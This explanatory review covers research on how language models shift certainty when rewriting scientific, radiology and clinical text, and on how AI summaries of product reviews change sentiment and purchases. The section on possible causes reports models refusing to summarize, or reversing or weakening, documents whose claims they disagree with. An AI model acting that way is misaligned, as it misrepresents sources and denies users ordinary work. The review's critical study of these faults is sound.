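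The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, belongs to one of the model families it was scoring, which could have biased these results. The classifier also found more decreases than increases in certainty in GPT-5.4-mini's own news versions (16.4% against 10.8%), so the tendency to lower certainty is probably real. Language models therefore don't always inflate certainty. They did for most combinations of model and text in the study, but not when GPT-5.4 rewrote science as news. Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May 2026, so their results don't cover models released since then.

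When the models always chose the most likely word, distortion of scientific sentences rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional changes increased certainty. The firmer wording is therefore often the most probable one for these models, and some randomness in word choice sometimes preserves the hedge.

### Repeated rewriting

Text is often rewritten more than once, for example when someone pastes a summary into a chatbot to shorten it again. To imitate this, each model paraphrased its own output up to five times, and the judge compared every version with the original sentence.

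In science, most of the change came with the first paraphrase and the rates then levelled off, but in radiology more sentences gained certainty with further paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of sentences made more certain grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth versions, while the share made less certain stayed below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3.

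One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). Later versions changed the wording to "may be present" and then "are present". Each change is small enough to pass as a paraphrase, but the last version states as fact what was only a possibility in the first.

The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones (4.84 against 1.54), so they had more hedges left to lose after the first round. In the two models whose sequences the researchers plotted, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-5.4-nano, a radiology sentence that had become more certain than its source rarely went back, whereas one that had become less certain was more likely to switch. This is probably because each round starts from the previous version, so once a model has removed "could", later rounds have no sign that it was there.

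The experiment had no human comparison, so it can't show whether doubt would disappear at the same pace when people paraphrase one another. It also used the same model at every step, and a chain of models with different tendencies might produce different results.

### Whole abstracts and reports

Isolated sentences allow a clean measurement, but people more often ask for a rewrite of a whole document. The researchers therefore gave the five original models 500 abstracts from 2020 and 800 sets of X-ray findings, each containing at least one uncertain sentence. The models paraphrased each abstract and summarized it in one sentence. They also paraphrased each set of findings and explained it to patients. The judge identified the claims or observations that appeared in both the original and the rewrite, then compared how certain each one was in the two texts.

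Distortion was much less common than in the sentence tests. It affected 15% to 25% of matched claims from abstracts and 2% to 5% of matched sentences from X-ray reports. But the changes to abstracts leaned more strongly toward certainty, with 3.1 to 11.3 increases in certainty for every decrease. In radiology, the ratio ranged from 0.9 for Llama 3.3 to 4.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The low radiology figures are rates per sentence, and most sentences in an X-ray report describe findings without expressing doubt. A reader is more likely to care whether anything in the report has changed. If every report has six sentences and each sentence has an independent 2% to 5% chance of distortion, about 11% to 26% of reports would contain at least one distorted sentence.

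These results are also less reliable than the sentence results. The researchers tested the radiology version of the judge on 160 pairs with known answers, but they used the same pairs to improve its prompt and had no independent raters. They didn't run a test like this for abstracts. Because the judge compares only claims that appear in both texts, it can't detect when a summary leaves out a tentative finding.

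The study's only summaries in the strict sense are the single-sentence summaries of abstracts, and the published rates combine them with the paraphrases. A paraphrase of a whole abstract contains more claims than one sentence, so the paraphrases probably dominate the average. The study is therefore good evidence about rewriting but only indirect evidence about summaries.

### How people report science

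Journalists and press officers also change how certain a finding sounds. Belem and colleagues found a rate of 23.9% for human-written science news, well below every model's rate. But the comparison was uncontrolled, and the choice of findings may have favoured the journalists. The researchers kept only findings whose news version earlier raters had scored at least 4 out of 5 for matching the paper's content, which excluded the least faithful human versions. They did not filter the models' rewrites this way.

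Human raters found far more changes in pairs from the same collection. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, asked people with relevant degrees to rate the certainty of findings in papers and of the matching statements in news stories and tweets. Certainty differed in 60% of pairs. It rose in about 33%, which implies that it fell in about 27%, a ratio of rises to falls of only 1.2. The raters scored each text separately on a four-point scale, and their agreement was low (an average kappa of 0.20). With so much disagreement, the true share of pairs that differ is probably below 60%, and the true ratio of rises to falls may be higher than 1.2.

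A human rate of 60% would fall in the middle of the models' range, so the evidence that models distort certainty more than journalists do depends on one LLM judge and one filtered sample.

An earlier paper, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), traced much of the exaggeration in news to university press offices. It compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. Its scale for causal claims rises from "associated with" through "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases", so dropping a hedge counts as exaggeration. Where the research had found only a correlation, 33% of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the article did. These press offices were less restrained than the writers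 of the expert digest that Peters and Chin-Yee used as their human baseline.

When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study under the same title with press releases from 2014 and 2015 and found similar rates of 82% and 16%. In their sample, 27% of the press releases overstated causal claims. They did not replicate the corresponding result for exaggerated health advice, possibly because the coding counted harmless additions, such as a warning not to eat too much chocolate, as exaggeration.

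Both studies are observational, so they can't prove that the press releases caused the overstatements. Still, the pattern resembles the models' repeated paraphrases of radiology sentences. A journalist who works from a press release may never see the hedge that the press officer removed. Even a faithful AI summary of that press release, or of a news story based on it, would repeat the overstatement.

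Not every step on such a scale matters to readers. Bratton and colleagues cite later work in which readers did not consistently distinguish "associated with" from "linked to" or "might cause". If that holds for rewrites by language models, some of the slight changes the judge counted would make no practical difference, though changing "might" to "is" would still matter.

### Asking the model to preserve certainty

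The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to the scientific prompts, telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (invent content), and to preserve the original degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions.

The first two instructions cut increases and decreases in certainty by similar proportions, so increases remained more common. Adding the instruction about certainty brought the ratio of increases to decreases down to about 1 or below. The share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than their source fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share that sounded less certain fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%.

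Balanced errors are an improvement for someone who reads many rewritten findings, because they no longer add up to an exaggerated picture of a field. They help little when a reader relies on a single rewrite, which still has about a 40% chance of sounding more or less certain than it should. Some of that 40% is probably false alarms, given the judge's record on equally certain pairs. The researchers did not test these instructions on radiology sentences, but Du and colleagues found that a warning prompt reduced the loss of doubt in other clinical text without eliminating it.

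### Possible causes

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they support and weaken claims they oppose. They asked each model how far it supported or opposed each scientific finding, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was close to zero, at about −0.1.

A model's strong beliefs can make its summaries less faithful. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of official-sounding documents that were identical except for their central claim, which the models accepted in one version and rejected in the other. Every model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, summarized the documents it disagreed with less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some weakened "confirmed" to "claims", some refused the task, and some reversed the claim without warning. The gap was close to zero on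 questions where the models had no firm belief, such as open scientific problems. Models are unlikely to hold firm beliefs about many findings in science news because the findings are new, which would explain why belief made so little difference in the rewriting study.

There is stronger evidence for genre as a cause. Asking for a news story instead of a paraphrase raised Claude Haiku 4.5's distortion rate by 26.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 15.1. Both models adopted stock phrases from science journalism. For example, one source reported studies that "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate, and Claude wrote that "Scientists have discovered" this. But genre can't be the whole explanation, because certainty also changed in plain paraphrases of the same findings and in rewritten radiology sentences, even though radiology has well-established ways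 of expressing doubt.

The third candidate is preference training, a form of post-training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, its best-known form. The models used more weakening phrases than strengthening ones before this training and fewer afterwards. Among the answers that people rated for such training, weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of those rejected and 4.47% of those chosen. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked emphasis.

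More recent systems have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Their accuracy in choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. The researchers reduced the bias by finding and removing the direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging.

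These experiments concern a model's doubt about its own answers, whereas a summary has to report someone else's doubt. A model might learn to avoid "I'm not sure" without learning to delete an author's "may". Preference training can also increase hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often after training on preferences from an LLM judge. The effect seems to depend on what the raters reward, which would fit the different tendencies of the GPT, Claude and Gemini families.

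Zahraei and colleagues examined summaries at successive stages of training. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3, the gap in faithfulness between accepted and rejected claims was 6.3 points after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 26.1 points after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Preference training can therefore make summaries less faithful, but the documents contained claims chosen to provoke disagreement, and Tulu 3's main new fault was reversing the claim. Applying the certainty judge to summaries of ordinary findings at the same training stages would test the hypothesis directly.

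Many rewrites still changed in certainty after the instruction had removed the lean. None of these causes explains that, but poor control over words for degrees of certainty might. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions and asked them to choose the best phrase for each from scales such as "very unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually gave the same answer to the same input, but their choices often did not follow the order of the numbers. They did worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was than when describing how likely an event was. Supplying the relevant statistics did not solve the problem.

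Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found a related weakness in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average confidence behind different hedges varied little, so a model's "probably" and "possibly" could mean nearly the same degree of confidence. If a model doesn't separate such words reliably, replacing one hedge with another will sometimes raise certainty and sometimes lower it. The errors that remained after the instruction also went in both directions, although neither study tested rewriting.

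Rewriting by language models does not always make text more assertive. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied people writing essays and found that heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. In a separate test, models changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. Taking no side is different from expressing doubt about a finding, but a general preference for bold statements would not explain the increase in neutral essays.

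### Training models to keep a source's doubt

Belem and colleagues suggest training models on rewrites that preserve the source's level of certainty, or penalizing models during training when they change it. They tested neither idea, and the closest methods other researchers have tried were designed for different problems.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The researchers sample several answers to the same question, measure how often they contradict one another, add hedges that match the level of agreement, and train the model on the results. These hedges reflect the model's uncertainty, but a faithful summary must convey the author's, even when the model's own answers all agree.

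*Sci2Pol* comes closer to the task because its researchers trained models on policy briefs based on scientific papers. They report that the trained model kept more closely to each study's scope and more consistently avoided causal claims that the study did not support. They based this conclusion on a qualitative comparison of outputs and did not measure certainty.

The rewriting study also proposes a method that needs no training. A program could generate several rewrites, compare each with the source and discard those that change its certainty. Checking each rewrite individually would address the errors that remain despite instructions. The method's success would depend on the judge, and a filter using GPT-5.4-mini would probably also discard some sound rewrites.

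## Summaries of clinical notes: possible diagnoses stated as definite

A doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" in a patient's notes knows the evidence may also fit something else and may order another scan, but is more likely to start treatment if the word "possible" is missing. Du and colleagues measured how often language models drop the "possible" when they condense or simplify clinical documents. The rates they found are far higher than those in the study of rewritten X-ray reports, but much of the difference comes from what each study counted.

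### What a hedge tells the next clinician

Doctors are often unsure whether a patient has pneumonia. University of Utah Health (2024) described an analysis of more than two million hospital visits in which the diagnosis changed between arrival and discharge more than half the time. According to HealthDay's report on the same research, *Discordant Pneumonia Diagnosis From Presentation to Discharge Common*, 36% of patients first diagnosed with pneumonia no longer had that diagnosis at discharge, and 58% of emergency department notes expressed uncertainty. Chest X-rays are often inconclusive. In *Automated identification of pneumonia in chest radiograph reports in critically ill patients*, doctors sorted nearly 2,500 reports from intensive care and could not class 42% of them as positive or negative. Only 6.5% described pneumonia as certain or highly likely.

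The choice of hedge also carries information. *Diagnostic accuracy of clinical examination to identify life- and limb-threatening injuries* compared clinicians' first diagnoses of trauma patients with the injuries they turned out to have. Diagnoses marked "possibly", "rule out" or "?" were wrong more often than those marked "likely" or left unqualified, though they also caught a larger share of the real injuries. If a summary removes "possibly", readers can't tell which of these groups a diagnosis came from.

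An unqualified diagnosis is harder to interpret. Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021), in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, examined 420 admissions to a London hospital for which a doctor had recorded a single working diagnosis. The doctors expressed no uncertainty in 74% of these diagnoses and described none as definite or confirmed. A reader therefore can't tell whether a bare "pneumonia" is a firm conclusion or a first impression.

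Some hedges are not worth keeping. *The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide for radiologists, distinguishes useful statements of uncertainty from wording that only avoids commitment and leaves the referring doctor unsure what to do. A measure that counts every lost hedge equally will penalize a summary even for removing the second kind.

### How the benchmark works

Du and colleagues selected 1,200 documents from a larger pool, 200 of each of six types: three sections of hospital discharge summaries, two sections of radiology reports, and whole pathology reports. A program had already searched the pool for pairs made up of a medical condition (the target) and the word or phrase that shows how firmly the writer asserted it (the cue). In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the target is the embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and the cue is "cannot be excluded". The program used word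 lists and rules, because the researchers did not want a language model to produce the labels for grading other language models. It sorted the pairs into five levels of certainty, and the researchers favoured documents whose pairs covered several levels. The chosen documents contain 9,184 pairs.

| Level | Examples of cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
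| Probably present | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Mentioned only as something to check | "rule out", "?" | 706 |

For each document, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b each wrote a short handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. They did both tasks twice, once with a baseline prompt and once with a guarded prompt, which added instructions not to include anything absent from the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. All three models are from 2025, and none was its developer's strongest.

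The researchers scored the outputs on five measures:

- Target retention is the share of all pairs whose condition appears in the output.
- Uncertainty retention is the share of retained pairs that keep their original level.
- Certainty assertion is the share of retained pairs that lose their cue entirely and become flat statements.
- Partial shift is the share of retained pairs that move toward certainty but keep some hedge.
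- Over-hedging is the share of retained pairs that move away from certainty.

Only target retention takes omissions into account.

### One hundred statements in, 24 out unchanged

Multiplying the published rates shows what would happen to 100 source statements in Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs. One column is off by one because of rounding.

| Outcome | Handoff, baseline | Handoff, guarded | Patient, baseline | Patient, guarded |
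|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition still mentioned | 55 | 68 | 33 | 37 |
| At its original level | 24 | 42 | 11 | 16 |
| As a flat assertion | 23 | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Closer to certainty, still hedged | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| More hedged than before | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not accounted for | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With the baseline prompt, Haiku's handoff summaries mentioned 55 of the 100 conditions. The number stated as definite was almost as high as the number kept at their original level of certainty. The guarded prompt led Haiku to include more conditions and keep more of their hedges. The other two models, Gemini and gpt-oss-120b, behaved similarly. With the baseline prompt, each turned 38% of the statements it kept into definite ones. With the guarded prompt, Gemini did this to 24% and gpt-oss-120b to 29%.

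The versions for patients were worse. Haiku mentioned only a third of the conditions, and across the three models 43% to 45% of the retained statements became flat assertions. The guarded prompt lowered this to 34% to 40%. But for Haiku, the number of flat assertions per 100 source statements barely changed, because it mentioned more conditions and so had more chances to overstate one. Du and colleagues point out that patients usually can't check the evidence behind a diagnosis and may accept a definite statement as fact.

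A summary can drop a hedge without misleading the patient. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, radiologists and general practitioners judged 10.5% of the AI-written patient versions potentially misleading. That rate can't be compared directly with the rate of lost hedges, because the reviewers were looking for any serious problem, and in a different kind of report.

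### Recognizing doubt without preserving it

Du and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash loses hedges because it doesn't understand them. They gave it 500 of the pairs, 100 from each level, with a short excerpt and definitions of the levels. It chose the right level for 78.4% of them, but its baseline handoff summaries had kept the right level for only 45.6% of the conditions they mentioned. The researchers infer that the model can recognize doubt but gives it low priority when condensing a text. The guarded prompt supports this inference, since asking the model to preserve hedges raised the 45.6% figure to 62.5%.

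Models probably still lose some doubt because they fail to recognize it. Gemini's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 94.6 out of 100 for conditions that were definitely absent but only 67.0 for "possible" conditions, the lowest of the five levels. When ranking five statements from most to least certain, the model got the whole order right 48% of the time. The test was also easier than summarizing, where a model must track many statements in a long document with no definitions to consult.

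### How far to trust the 40%

The figure that roughly two in five retained statements become definite comes from a program with several weaknesses. Over a third of the pairs are definite absences, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which contain no doubt to remove. Du and colleagues explain how the program finds a condition in the output, but not how it assigns a level. If it searches for the cues on its list, it could count "You do not have pneumonia" as a definite statement that the patient has pneumonia, because the sentence contains none of the nine cues for absence.

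The paper doesn't report results for each level, so the effect of this could be large. If Haiku's baseline handoff summaries kept absences as often as other statements, about 19 of the 55 surviving statements would be absences and 36 would express some kind of doubt. If all 23 flat assertions came from those 36, the model removed the doubt from nearly two thirds of them. If the program misread all 19 absences, only the other four flat assertions were real losses, about a tenth of the 36. Neither extreme is likely, but the range can't be narrowed from the published figures.

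Reworded hedges pose a similar problem. "We can't tell yet whether this is pneumonia" is a faithful way to explain doubt to a patient, but it contains none of the listed cues. Uncertainty retention, certainty assertion, partial shift and over-hedging should together cover every retained statement, yet they add up to between 84% and 93%, which suggests that the program could not classify some wording. The paper does not explain the gap, which is widest in the patient versions, whose wording probably departs furthest from the source. If the gap consists of unrecognized hedges, at least those hedges were not counted as certainty assertions.

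The program can also mark an accurate summary as overconfident. The notes on a hospital stay may mention "possible pneumonia" on the first day and treatment for confirmed pneumonia on the third. The benchmark has no level for definite presence, so the program would record only "possible pneumonia" and could treat a summary that correctly states pneumonia as having lost a hedge. If a condition appears with two different cues, the program keeps the one that adds a level missing from the document's set, even when a later statement supersedes that cue.

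The missing level also makes the errors look more one-sided than they are. The baseline outputs had between 19 and 39 shifts toward certainty for every shift away from it. The program could not count summaries that changed a confirmed "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia", because the benchmark contains no confirmed diagnoses. The models could still have replaced "likely" with "possible" but seldom did, so the lean toward certainty is probably real, though smaller than those ratios imply.

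The source labels contain errors too. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs and judged that 82% had been extracted correctly, so even a perfect summary would probably score well below 100%. They report no similar check of how the program scored the models' outputs. The published cue list also puts "possible" and "could be" in two levels.

Finally, no clinicians summarized the same documents, so there is no human baseline. Fox and colleagues found uncertainty recorded as fact in clinicians' own notes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* found that ChatGPT-4o used terms for diagnostic certainty slightly more consistently than trainee doctors did. But terms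 can be consistent without matching the certainty of the source, and neither comparison measured how many hedges were kept.

The benefit of the guarded prompt is better established than the 40% figure, because the same program scored both conditions. The comparison may still overstate the benefit, because a model told to stay close to the source will reuse more of the source's exact phrases, which makes hedges in the summary easier for the program to find.

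### Why another study found changes in only 2% to 5%

When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite whole sets of X-ray findings, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 3.4%. In the baseline tests by Du and colleagues, the same model turned 42% to 45% of the statements it retained into definite ones. The choice of models therefore can't explain the gap, but the studies differed in almost everything else.

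| | Du and colleagues | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Condense for a clinician or rewrite for a patient | Paraphrase in no more sentences than the original, or explain each observation to a patient |
| Unit | A condition and its cue | A sentence |
| Denominator | Retained conditions that had a listed cue | All matched sentences, with or without a hedge |
| Detector | Word lists and rules | LLM judge |
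| Result | 38% to 45% became flat assertions | 2% to 5% became more or less certain |

Much of the gap comes from counting all sentences, since most sentences in an X-ray report express no doubt. Between 1.4% and 3.3% of all sentences became more certain, depending on the model. If one sentence in six was hedged, or about one per report, and only hedged sentences became more certain, the models made 8% to 20% of them more certain. When the same researchers tested X-ray sentences in isolation, models raised the certainty of 25% to 30% of the most tentative ones.

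The task probably matters too. A handoff summary has to be concise, and leaving out "possible" saves a word. Belem and colleagues asked for patient explanations as a numbered list with one sentence per observation, which leaves room to keep every hedge.

The effect of the detectors is harder to estimate. An LLM judge can classify "we can't tell yet" as doubt when a word list may miss it, but the researchers had not validated their judge on whole reports against independent human ratings. Running that judge on the other study's summaries, and having clinicians check a sample, would show how much of the gap comes from the detectors.

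The rate among hedged statements is more useful to someone reading a summary, because only those statements can lose their doubt. The two studies no longer conflict on this measure. The X-ray results imply that models strengthen between 8% and 30% of hedged statements. After accounting for the absences, the handoff results are compatible with any rate from a tenth to two thirds.

### What clinicians change in AI drafts

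A clinician often reviews AI-written text before it enters the record and could restore a missing hedge. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied how clinicians edited hedges at University of California clinics that used two commercial AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into draft notes. The researchers did not name the vendors or their models. They compared 62,811 sections of draft notes with the versions that clinicians signed.

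Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make a draft more tentative when they rewrite it. Their rewording added hedges to text that had none in 4,803 sections and removed all the hedges from the reworded text in 3,135.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the counts, because the reworded passages also became longer. Their average length rose by 43%, from 3.8 to 5.45 words per section, while the number of hedges rose by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381. The rate therefore went from about 2.9 hedges per 100 words before editing to 3.0 after. The word list includes "or" and "if", which longer text is likely to contain whether or not it expresses more doubt. It also has 386 terms that count toward uncertainty and only 46 toward certainty, so added text will usually score as more uncertain.

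Direct substitutions are better evidence because length can't explain them. Clinicians most often changed "likely" to "possibly" (71 times), and they changed "likely" to "possible" another 20 times. Neither reverse change was among the ten most common substitutions. Some clinicians evidently found the drafts too confident, but they made only 91 of these changes in nearly 63,000 sections.

These edits also can't show that the scribes removed doubt. The source was a conversation, and a clinician may add a hedge to record a doubt that nobody voiced during the visit. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. About 90% of sections had no rewording related to hedging, but the study can't show whether those drafts were suitably hedged or had errors that nobody noticed.

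### Do lost hedges change decisions?

A direct test would give clinicians the same case with and without the hedge and compare what they do. Du and colleagues plan such a study but have not reported one. The closest evidence is research on how doctors respond to diagnostic labels and to their own doubt.

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and 4.1% of these entries mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested 8.8% of this group for a blood clot in the lung, compared with 13.4% of the others. The tests they did order for this group came about 15 minutes later than those for the others.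 Yet over the next 30 days, doctors diagnosed clots at nearly the same rate in both groups (1.2% and 1.1%), which suggests that the mention of heart failure led doctors to find some clots late.

A summary that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" likewise gives the next doctor a ready explanation, and the doctor may look less hard for another. The comparison is imperfect because every patient in the study did have heart failure, and the entries differed in whether they named a condition, not in how firmly they asserted it. Ly and colleagues also could not rule out that patients who blamed their symptoms on heart failure had influenced both the nurse and the doctor, and they had no data on whether the delays caused harm.

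Doubt affects care more directly when a clinic's routine depends on it. *Use of chest X-ray in the assessment of community acquired pneumonia* tested a routine in which primary care doctors ordered an X-ray for every suspected case of pneumonia unless they were sure of the diagnosis. When doctors were "unsure" or "quite sure", they sent 97% of patients for an X-ray under the routine, compared with 33% in the control group. Under such a routine, a patient could miss an X-ray because a summary left out the doctor's doubt.

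The effect on treatment may be smaller. In the same trial, the extra X-rays did not measurably reduce antibiotic prescribing, and doctors prescribed antibiotics after about one in four negative X-rays. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* described the diagnosis partly as a way to get a patient treated and admitted. If a doctor would treat "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" the same way at first, omitting "possible" matters more later, when the patient isn't improving and someone has to decide whether to reconsider the diagnosis.

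A lost hedge can also affect hospital records. Chen and colleagues note that British clinical coders, who translate notes into standard codes, may accept a "probable" diagnosis but not a "likely" or "query" one. The five-level scale puts "likely" and "probable" at the same level, so a summary that changed one to the other would count as faithful, but the change could affect which diagnosis the hospital reports.

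Leaving out a possible diagnosis may be more dangerous than overstating it, and the models omitted about half of the conditions from their baseline handoff summaries. In the research on two million hospital visits, doctors did not at first diagnose some patients' pneumonia. CIDRAP's *VA study finds diagnostic uncertainty is common with pneumonia* reports that 22% of these patients received antibiotics late and 14.4% died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% of patients whose diagnosis did not change. The patients diagnosed late were also sicker, so the delay may not explain the additional deaths.

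## Summaries of product reviews: changed sentiment and changed purchases

Du and colleagues plan to test whether losing a hedge changes what clinicians decide. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on shoppers, using summaries that changed a review's tone rather than its certainty. The study measured how often summaries changed the tone and whether this affected what people chose to buy.

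Six language models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews. Each summary covered one review or interview, so this part of the study doesn't test the paragraphs that shopping sites generate from many reviews.

### Measuring a change in tone

GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. If the two labels differed, the researchers counted a sentiment shift.

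One reviewer called a Samsung tablet fun and useful, praised its apps and speed, and wrote "I still really enjoy it most of the time". The reviewer also complained about the storage, the connection and the battery, and was returning the tablet. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary kept the complaints and the return, and mentioned the customization options and the apps, but left out the rest of the praise. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative.

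The measure has only three labels, so it doesn't distinguish ambivalence from indifference. A peer reviewer of the paper objected to giving mixed texts a single label, and Alessa and colleagues replied that they were looking for broad shifts in tone, not subtle ones. The measure also gives a slight change near the border between two labels the same weight as a complete reversal.

To check the judge, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the star ratings of 500 random Amazon reviews. With the stars grouped into three classes, 92% of the predictions matched the reviewers' ratings. If the judge mislabels 8% of texts, and its errors on a review and on the summary are unrelated, about 15% of faithful summaries would appear to have changed tone, which is as high as the lowest rates in the study. The real false-alarm rate is probably well below that, because the judge would often make the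 same mistake on both texts, and some reviewers give stars that don't fit their words. But the check included no interviews, and it used random reviews, while the study used the 1,000 longest, which are more likely to mix praise and criticism.

### Results for six older models

The table gives the percentage of summaries that changed tone and the percentage that favoured the start of the source.

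| Model | Reviews, tone changed | Interviews, tone changed | Reviews, start favoured | Interviews, start favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0 | 24.8 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5 | 21.9 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9 | 22.1 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5 | 26.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8 | 45.9 | 19.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5 | 41.9 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

The published paper reports that tone changed in 26.42% of cases on average, compared with 21.86% in the preprint. The whole difference comes from Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which the researchers added after a peer reviewer asked about them. Adding these models also raised the average for favouring the start of the source text from 5.94% to 10.12%.

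These rates are now of historical interest because none of the six models is close to the best models of December 2026. The first four in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and four of the six have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The two newest models changed the tone of interviews most often, even though their summaries matched the content of every part of the source more closely than the older models' summaries did.

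Across all the reviews, the most common shift was from positive to neutral. A plausible reason is that a summary lists the feature mentioned in "I love that you can make all different homepages" but leaves out the delight. By contrast, ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reported that the models lean positive. It also said the tablet summary played down the complaints, although the judge had found that summary more negative than the review.

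The study didn't compare the models with people writing summaries. When a peer reviewer pointed this out, the researchers agreed, but argued that people could never write summaries on this scale, so what matters is whether the models' errors are acceptable. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to use a model, but the study doesn't show whether a person condensing the same 1,000 reviews would change their tone less often.

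### Favouring the start of a text

To test whether summaries favour the start of a text, the researchers divided each source into thirds and used embeddings to score the summary's similarity to each. They counted a summary as favouring the start if its score for the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle third, regardless of its score for the final third.

The average differences were small. GPT-3.5's summaries scored 0.848 for similarity to the beginning of the reviews, 0.826 for the middle and 0.825 for the end. Such differences were statistically significant for all five models in the published tests, but with 1,000 texts even a small difference will be significant.

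A tilt toward the start isn't always a fault, either. Many reviewers open with their verdict, and a good summary should reflect it. Alessa and colleagues argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The editor handling their paper replied, "If this were true, there would be no point in summarization." The tilt does harm when a text changes direction, as when a reviewer begins with praise and discovers faults later. The tablet review followed this pattern, but GPT-3.5's summary still mentioned the faults.

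### The purchase experiment

For the purchase experiment, the researchers used neutral or negative reviews whose summaries had wrongly turned positive. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that they deliberately chose extreme changes. They recruited 70 people to read either the original reviews or the summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

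The paper's abstract describes this as people being "32% more likely to purchase". The gap is 32 percentage points if both figures are rounded first. In relative terms, people chose the product 60% more often.

ScienceBlog reports that participants chose between two products of the same kind from different manufacturers. One product had a summary that had turned positive, and the other had text that kept its original tone. With two options, 50% means no preference. If this account is correct, the 52% means that the original reviews left people almost indifferent between the two products, not that half of them wanted something with a poor review.

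The experiment is good evidence that a wrongly positive summary can change a choice. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even though the main test seems to have treated each person's several choices as independent. But the experiment can't show how much AI summaries change purchases in general, because most summaries don't turn a bad review into a good one. The six models changed the tone of 22% of reviews on average. Even if every change had been toward positive and had the full 32-point effect, purchases across all the reviews would have risen by only 7 points. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would probably discourage buyers, so the real average effect could be close to zero or negative.

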